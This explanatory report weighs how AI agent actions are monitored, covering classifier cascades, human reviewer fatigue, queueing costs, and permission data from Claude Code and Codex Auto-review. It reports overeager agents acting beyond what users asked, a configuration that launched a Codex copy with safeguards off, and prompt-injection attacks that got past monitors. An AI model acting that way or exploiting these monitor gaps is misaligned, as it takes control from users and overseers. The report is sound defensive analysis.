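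The evidence for greater robustness is also weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the saving in computing. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. They would have expected fewer than two at the rate for the cascade with a small classifier, so the difference between these designs could easily be luck.

### Gemini's two thresholds

Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange on its own but needs the second stage to refuse one. Google DeepMind tested a design in which the probe can do both on its own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats requests that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and it sends the rest to a Gemini model with instructions to classify them.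 This is the same three-way division as letting an action through, asking about it or blocking it.

To set the thresholds, the researchers start by supposing that the large model classifies every request. They sort the requests by probe score and work inwards from both ends, assigning more of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring ones to the probe. At each step they extend whichever end adds less error for each large-model call it avoids. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some requests that the large model gets wrong. The middle band left for the large model doesn't have to be symmetrical.

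This procedure needs a single measure of error, so the researchers had to decide how to weigh false alarms against misses. They gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate on attacks, and 2 to the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses because real attacks are very rare, which is known as the base-rate problem. They considered occasional false alarms on the lookalike questions acceptable.

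The weights apply to rates, so they don't mean that one false alarm is worse than one missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weighting the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same calculation, if the invented company has a base rate of one in 10,000, a needless review costs it $12, and a missed chance to stop a dangerous action costs it $4,000, it should weight the false alarm rate about 30 times as heavily as the miss rate.

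The choice of weights can decide which classifier looks better. With the final weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the probe the researchers selected for further tests had 2.64%. An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The probe then had the lower weighted error, 0.88% against 1.32%, but it missed 17% of short, plainly worded attacks instead of 9%. The researchers changed the weights because the miss rates were so high.

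Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than either alone. Escalating about 8% of requests gave the lowest error, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Escalating more than that raised the error again. A cascade could also do better than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

The confidence intervals are wide, however, and overlap for most of the settings. The curve also comes from the test data, which tends to make the best setting look better than it is. The study supports the idea that a company can escalate too much, but other companies should not copy the 8% figure.

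### Why more escalation can raise the error

An escalation does harm when the cheap check was right and the stronger one overrules it. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, measure this with what they call the delegation value of a case:

*v* = (probability the stronger model gives the correct answer) − (probability the cheap probe gives it)

Escalation helps when *v* is positive and hurts when it is negative. The usual rule, like Chow's, ignores *v* and escalates the cases the probe is least certain about. In one of the paper's examples, the probe correctly rated a routine wrist-scan report as low-stakes, with a score of 0.05. The uncertainty rule escalated it, and the stronger model wrongly rated it high-stakes with near certainty. In another, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly rated the conversation low-stakes, and the rule didn't escalate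 it because it wasn't among the most uncertain cases. The stronger model would have classified it correctly.

Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict *v* and escalated only when the prediction was high enough. With a budget of 35% of inputs, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with escalating the most uncertain cases. Their method also left part of the budget unused when further calls didn't improve results. A rule that always fills its quota has to escalate cases with a negative *v* once it runs out of better ones.

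Averaging the two scores is a simpler safeguard. Equal weights halve both the damage from the stronger model's mistakes and the benefit from its corrections. Anthropic's final system uses a similar average on escalated exchanges, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the large classifier.

### Two checks that err together

So far, the invented company's stronger check has repeated only 5% of the cheap check's false alarms. The company has to measure this figure on flagged actions rather than ordinary harmless ones, because the flagged actions are the ones that look dangerous. For example, a command that empties a temporary folder might trip both checks for the same reason. If the stronger check repeated half of the false alarms, about 508 cases a day would reach people instead of 58.

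A second check also catches fewer dangerous actions if it shares the first check's errors. Suppose there were ten dangerous actions a day, both checks ran on every action, either could send an action to a person, and each missed 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses were independent, only 1% of dangerous actions would get past both, or about one every ten days. If they missed the same actions, the second check would catch nothing new, and one dangerous action would still get through every day.

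In practice, models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using models that grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. One of them, Jev, writes no text and only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so its errors might be expected to differ from a language model's. The researchers compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven test sets with the verdicts of three low-priced language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible, because most were on texts about which the human graders had also disagreed.

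This left little for a cascade to gain in accuracy. A cascade can beat its stronger model only on cases that the cheap model keeps and gets right but the stronger one would get wrong. On most test sets, a cascade starting with Jev could match the best language model at less than half the cost. But even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models in the second stage didn't help, because they made the same errors. The judges were assessing quality, not danger, so the exact figures may not carry over to monitors.

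Buying the second check from another company may not stop both models from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, make more similar errors. This is a reason to be cautious about using one model for both stages, as Claude Code's two-stage classifier does. But the study also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models that choose the better of two responses, found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one. A company should therefore measure how often the two models make the same errors on its own flagged actions before paying for a second vendor.

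A check that uses different information is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads Claude's activations, along with a small and a large classifier that both read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores were. Combining the probe with the large classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

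A stronger check can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach it, even if its own errors are very different from the first check's. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage jailbreak filter made up of a list of text patterns, a classifier that uses word and character frequencies and needs little compute, and a small neural network. On familiar kinds of prompts, the frequency classifier settled 80% of cases with nearly the best accuracy of any model tested, and its errors overlapped little with the neural network's. But its confidence was not a useful guide when attacks came from sources absent from its training data. It confidently labelled 72% of those attacks harmless, so they never reached the neural network.

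For the invented company, running the stronger check on the 98,991 actions that the cheap check lets through would cost about $990 a day. One of those actions is dangerous. If the stronger check had a 90% chance of flagging it, the extra checking would prevent $3,600 of harm a day on average. That would be worth paying for if the stronger check wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2% of those actions. If the two checks had the same blind spots and the chance was only 10%, the extra checking would prevent $400 of harm a day on average, and the company should keep the cascade.

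## How many cases human reviewers can judge well

The invented company's calculations assume that its reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous actions they see. The real rate may be far lower. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approving an agent's commands caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

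The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction.

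| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89% to only 89.6%.

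The testers had little to lose, so a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated might also take more care than usual. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, in a post announcing that product as the new default. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous and doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about 14% without reading anything. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers' habits were similar, the 17% early in a session reflects some judgment, but the 5% after 50 prompts reflects very little.

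Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

Even so, the figures show how much depends on *h*, the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop. The table gives the average harm that one review prevents at the invented company. About 0.9% of all flagged actions there are dangerous, rising to about 14% among those that the stronger check also flags.

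| Share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop | Value of reviewing an average flag | Value of reviewing a case that both checks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $36 | $558 |
| 17% | $7.60 | $118 |
| 13.6% | $6.10 | $95 |
| 5% | $2.20 | $35 |

If reviewers stop only 5% of dangerous actions, reviewing an average flag is worth barely more than the $2 it costs overnight, and a daytime review at $12 loses almost $10. Daytime reviews of average flags are worth their cost only if reviewers stop at least 27% of dangerous actions. Cases that both checks flagged are worth reviewing even at 5%, because a much larger share of them are dangerous.

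### When dangerous cases are rare

People do much better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some of what they approved was hardly dangerous, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 out of 34 allowed.

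Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Overreach also made up 39% of the requests, whereas Anthropic's test had one dangerous command in a whole session, and at the invented company about one flag in 112 is dangerous.

That difference in frequency may matter a great deal, because people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

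Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even then, only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it, but that should have made them less careful, if anything.

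Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, as if a monitor's threshold had been raised, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The average shift in threshold may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

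The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A company could therefore make its reviewers more lenient by repeatedly telling them that the action they reviewed was harmless.

For the invented company, the low-prevalence effect is another reason to put a stronger check before its human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers had the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment. If they read all 1,009 flags, about 1% of which are dangerous, they would miss 30% of the nine dangerous actions and stop about 6.3. If they read only the 58 cases that both checks flagged, they would miss about 16% of the remaining eight and stop about 6.8. The stronger check misses about one dangerous action a day, but the reviewers would more than make up for it by missing fewer of the rest. Miss rates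 for images may not carry over to commands, so the company should measure its own.

### Repeated requests

Alert fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as mostly harmless requests accumulate. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of tests and vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

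Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

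But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time either. This suggests that people respond less when many requests compete for their attention at once, or when they have seen the same request before, rather than simply wearing out as they work. An agent that asks four times about the same command may harm its reviewer's attention more than four agents that each ask about a different one.

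The study compared clinicians instead of running an experiment. Accepting an alert also isn't the same as judging it correctly, because overrides are often justified. In one contrary result, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders.

Total volume may still matter in other settings. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study by Slight and colleagues of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and covered a single point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused these differences.

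Developers who review code written by AI agents also seem to approve more of it and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to public software projects. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later parts of each person's record. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

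Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also lead to fewer comments. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. This is only weak evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation, because each reviewer's experience also grows over time.

In an interview for TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, said the company's coding agents can produce dozens of code changes in a day. He expects that reviewers who find perhaps 99% of the changes are fine will start approving them without checking them carefully. His account supports Axelsson's expectation that security officers would stop believing their alarms, but it includes no measurements, so it doesn't test that expectation.

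### Turan's capacity model

If reviewers do tire, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a monitor that scores the actions of a coding agent and escalates those above a threshold. After ℓ cases, the chance that the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* cases, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each case until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th case.

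Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the threshold is high, the monitor lets them through without escalating them. If it is low, the reviewer is too tired to notice them by the time they come up. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
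|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. But this result follows from the formula's assumptions about fatigue. Turan states that it comes from a simulation on 125 actions and that the shape of the fatigue curve is assumed, not measured in real reviewers. The model also leaves out rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which the radiologists' results contradict.

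The 64% to 72% range is no guide for a working company, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions. Turan judged that 83 of the 125, about two-thirds, needed approval or blocking, so a best rate of about two-thirds isn't surprising. At the invented company, only one action in 10,000 is dangerous.

Harmless cases use up attention that reviewers will need for later dangerous ones. Suppose the invented company's reviewers followed Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, started fresh each day, and met dangerous actions at random points in their shifts. Five reviewers sharing the 1,009 flags would read about 202 each and catch 38% of the dangerous actions, or 3.4 of the nine. One reviewer reading only the 58 cases from the cascade would catch 81%, or about 6.5 of eight. More harmless requests would lower both catch rates, whether they came from a badly set threshold or from someone raising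 the load on purpose.

### Staffing and waiting

Reviewing takes time even when reviewers don't get tired. At two minutes a case, the invented company would need at least five people, each working an eight-hour shift, to read all 1,009 flags. One person could read the 58 cases from the cascade in about two hours.

A reviewer who has enough hours in total can still keep agents waiting, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and review times vary widely around an average of *s* minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

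wait = *s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the reviewer's load, the share of the shift spent on reviews. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Cases in an eight-hour shift | Reviewer's load | Average wait before review | Average delay including review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 24% | Under a minute | 2.6 minutes |
| 120 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 192 | 80% | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
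| 216 | 90% | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 38 minutes | 40 minutes |

The ten-minute delay in the invented company's costs corresponds to a reviewer with a load of 80%. Adding 36 cases to that reviewer's day would raise the load to 95% and quadruple the average delay to 40 minutes. With a user's time worth $1 a minute, the cost of a review would rise from $12 to $42. Reviewing one of the company's middling flags would then cost more than the $40 of harm it prevents on average.

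These are long-run averages. At a load of 95%, a queue that starts empty would take days to build up fully, so agents would wait less if the reviewer cleared it every evening. Waits would be half as long if every review took exactly two minutes. But in either case, waits rise steeply near full load, so a company that wants quick answers has to pay reviewers for some idle time.

Reviewers who share a queue need less idle time to keep waits short. If five reviewers took the 1,009 flags from one shared queue, each would be busy 84% of the time and the average wait would be about 1.6 minutes. If each had a separate queue with a fifth of the flags, the average wait would be more than ten minutes.

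Nights are also expensive, because a reviewer has to be paid while waiting for cases. The $2 price of a review implies that a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so keeping one on duty around the clock costs $1,440 a day. With only 58 cases a day, that is about $25 each. The cost per case falls if the reviewer does other work between cases, but each request then interrupts that work.

Robotaxi companies already use large pools of people to help automated systems. Remote workers step in when a driverless car meets an uncertain or dangerous situation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 of its remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

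If 70 people are on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. This limits the average amount of help per ride but doesn't give the intervention rate. The cars might request help on every ride or on one in a hundred, and the staff might be idle for most of a shift or busy for nearly all of it.

Senator Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote helpers intervene in their autonomous vehicles. All seven replied, but none disclosed the figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure and the average length of a request, outsiders can't tell from the staffing figures whether the companies have enough helpers.

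### Fewer and richer requests

Sending people fewer requests shortens the queue but doesn't necessarily make them judge better. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the assistant's 18 actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no more than the people who had decided on all 18 actions.

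A third group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of requests to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People who decided on every action approved only 40% of the same seven actions. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan's design can't isolate the reason. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

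The content of requests may matter more than their number. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in them, since a person may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Garcia's company is building agents that sort through other agents' output and tell the reviewer what to ask or whom to call, instead of just handing over a ticket.

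*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many such ideas. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Another is batching, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. The proposals draw on research in other settings, and the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents.

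One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted something similar to batching: a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Participants also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. A batch can arrive at a better moment, but the agent has to wait for an answer or go ahead without one. If the invented company reviewed its cases in two batches during an eight-hour day, the average case would wait two hours. That would cost $120 if a user were waiting and nothing if the job were running overnight.

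### Rotation and planted test cases

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too much of the agents' code, and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and shorter shifts. Whether these measures would help depends on what causes the decline. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test suggests that shorter sessions might help, but a fresh reviewer shown the same uninformative requests won't read them more carefully for long. Removing the repeated reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study looks more promising than bringing in a different clinician.

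Planted test cases have stronger experimental support. Many countries require them in airport screening, where software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards displays a message that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted cases with 102 students who were looking for a letter T among similar Ls. Only a tenth of the 250 real trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that each contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the real trials, with no significant rise in false alarms.

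The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O, and detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. A company that plants only crude deletion commands might therefore help its reviewers spot deletions but not a subtle data leak.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same reviewing time on simulated scans. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image with enough planted targets mixed in to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the paper's two experiments, planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, so people became more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one.

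*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

A reviewer who stops actions more readily may still be worth having when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. To raise the dangerous share of its first monitor's flags from 0.9% to 10%, the invented company would have to plant about 102 fake dangerous cases a day. Reviewing them would cost about $204 a day, with no added cost for delay because nobody waits for the result of a fake case. If the miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as in Wolfe's experiment, the reviewers would stop about 1.3 more dangerous actions a day and prevent about $6,300 of harm. If each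 harmless action stopped by mistake costs $200, planting cases would save money unless reviewers wrongly stopped an extra 3% of the harmless actions flagged.

Because 14% of the 58 cases from the cascade are already dangerous, the company would have less need to change its reviewers' expectations. It should still plant some cases to measure *h*, because real dangerous actions are too few, and missed ones too hard to find, for a quick estimate. Reviewing 20 planted cases a day for five days would take about 40 minutes a day. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100, their true catch rate for that kind of case would probably be between about 70% and 90%, which would rule out a rate as low as the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

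## What coding agents show about intervention rates

Coding agents are the best-documented case of software that prompts people for permission too often. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how programmers responded to the prompts, and both now offer a mode in which a model answers most of them.

### What users did about the prompts

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. That rate doesn't prove they were careless, because even a perfect reviewer at the invented company, where one action in 10,000 is dangerous, would approve 99.99% of actions. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to say no.

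The number of users who turned off prompts is better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off, and 62% of users had used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, an instruction the agent sends directly to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

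Many of these rules allowed nearly anything. Anthropic reports that 5% permitted every shell command and another 43% permitted any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. An agent with permission to run Python can write and run a program that deletes files, so such a rule removes most of the protection. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case 48% of all users had such a rule, or only of those who wrote rules, in which case about 24% of all users did.

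Codex's users did much the same. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let the agent start another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off. The intervention rate a company sets can therefore be very different from the one its users end up with. If an agent asks about everything, many users will turn off almost all of its questions, possibly including the useful ones.

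*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but knowing about the risk didn't guarantee caution. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

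Prompts can also fail when people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action, with some reports counted in both groups. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. People rarely report uneventful sessions, so these counts don't measure how often prompts fail. Asking less often might have kept some of those 80 users from turning prompts off, but it wouldn't have made the uninformative prompts clearer.

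### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

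Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but the figures don't separate those out. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

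The two groups also contain different people. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Experience also doesn't always lead to more intervention. In Yu and colleagues' study of people reviewing agent-written code, the share of reviews that requested changes fell with experience from 11.2% to 5.6%.

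Agents interrupt users with questions as well as permission prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These questions also take up the user's time, so a company that counts only permission prompts will underestimate its intervention rate.

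Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This could mean that the agent improved or that people stopped paying attention, but the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes improvement more likely.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox and needs approval for certain actions outside it, such as connecting to a blocked network address, editing files outside the permitted folders or opening a new website. In manual mode, Codex asks the user for this approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative that keeps the same sandbox but has a second agent decide instead of the user.

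OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions gives a different intervention rate at each stage.

| Stage | Actions | Share of all actions | Share of reviewed actions | Share of denied actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent reviews | 720 | 7.2% | 100% | – |
| Second agent denies | 7 | 0.07% | 0.97% | 100% |
| Codex stops and asks the user | 3 | 0.03% | 0.42% | 43% |

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of 240 in this snapshot, compared with OpenAI's general figure of about 200. The sandbox also limited interruptions by letting many actions run without review. If it had been tighter and five times as many actions had needed review, the same denial rates would have produced 35 denials and 15 questions to the user.

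OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews of harmless actions to adjust the sandbox first. They can add a scratch folder to the permitted area or write a rule that allows one exact command, such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests. A rule that allows everything beginning with "python" would also reduce reviews, but it would let the agent run any Python code outside the sandbox without review.

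Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues used partly synthetic test sets to measure how many such actions Auto-review catches.

| Test set | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection that runs hostile code or leaks data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Difficult monitoring benchmark | 96.1% | 3.9% |

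When the prompt-injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share caught fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. In the monitoring benchmark, Auto-review got credit for a run if it rejected any of the run's actions, which is easier than rejecting the right one.

OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate for Auto-review. It reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, the false alarm rate would be 0.9%, but Auto-review may have been right to deny some requests that users approved carelessly.

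Auto-review did less well against prompt injection in an outside test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when nothing checked the agent's actions, and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

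No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, Claude Code's equivalent. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test mostly measured how well the models resisted attacks by themselves and could show very little about what auto mode added.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Most of Claude Code's actions never reach the auto mode classifier. Actions that only read or search files go ahead immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Users' narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones, such as permission to run anything in Python, which restores a check that many users had removed.

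The classifier's fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage receives the same input but reasons before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the whole system.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
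| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through another tenth of the overeager actions. If the invented company's monitor had these error rates, adding the reasoning stage would cut false blocks from about 8,500 a day to about 400. It would also let through about one more dangerous action a day, costing about $5,200. Adding the stage would therefore save money if each false block cost more than about 64 cents.

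The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps hostile instructions in a web page away from the classifier. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and can look up missing facts, although it rarely does. This gives it more evidence, but hostile text can reach it too.

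In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

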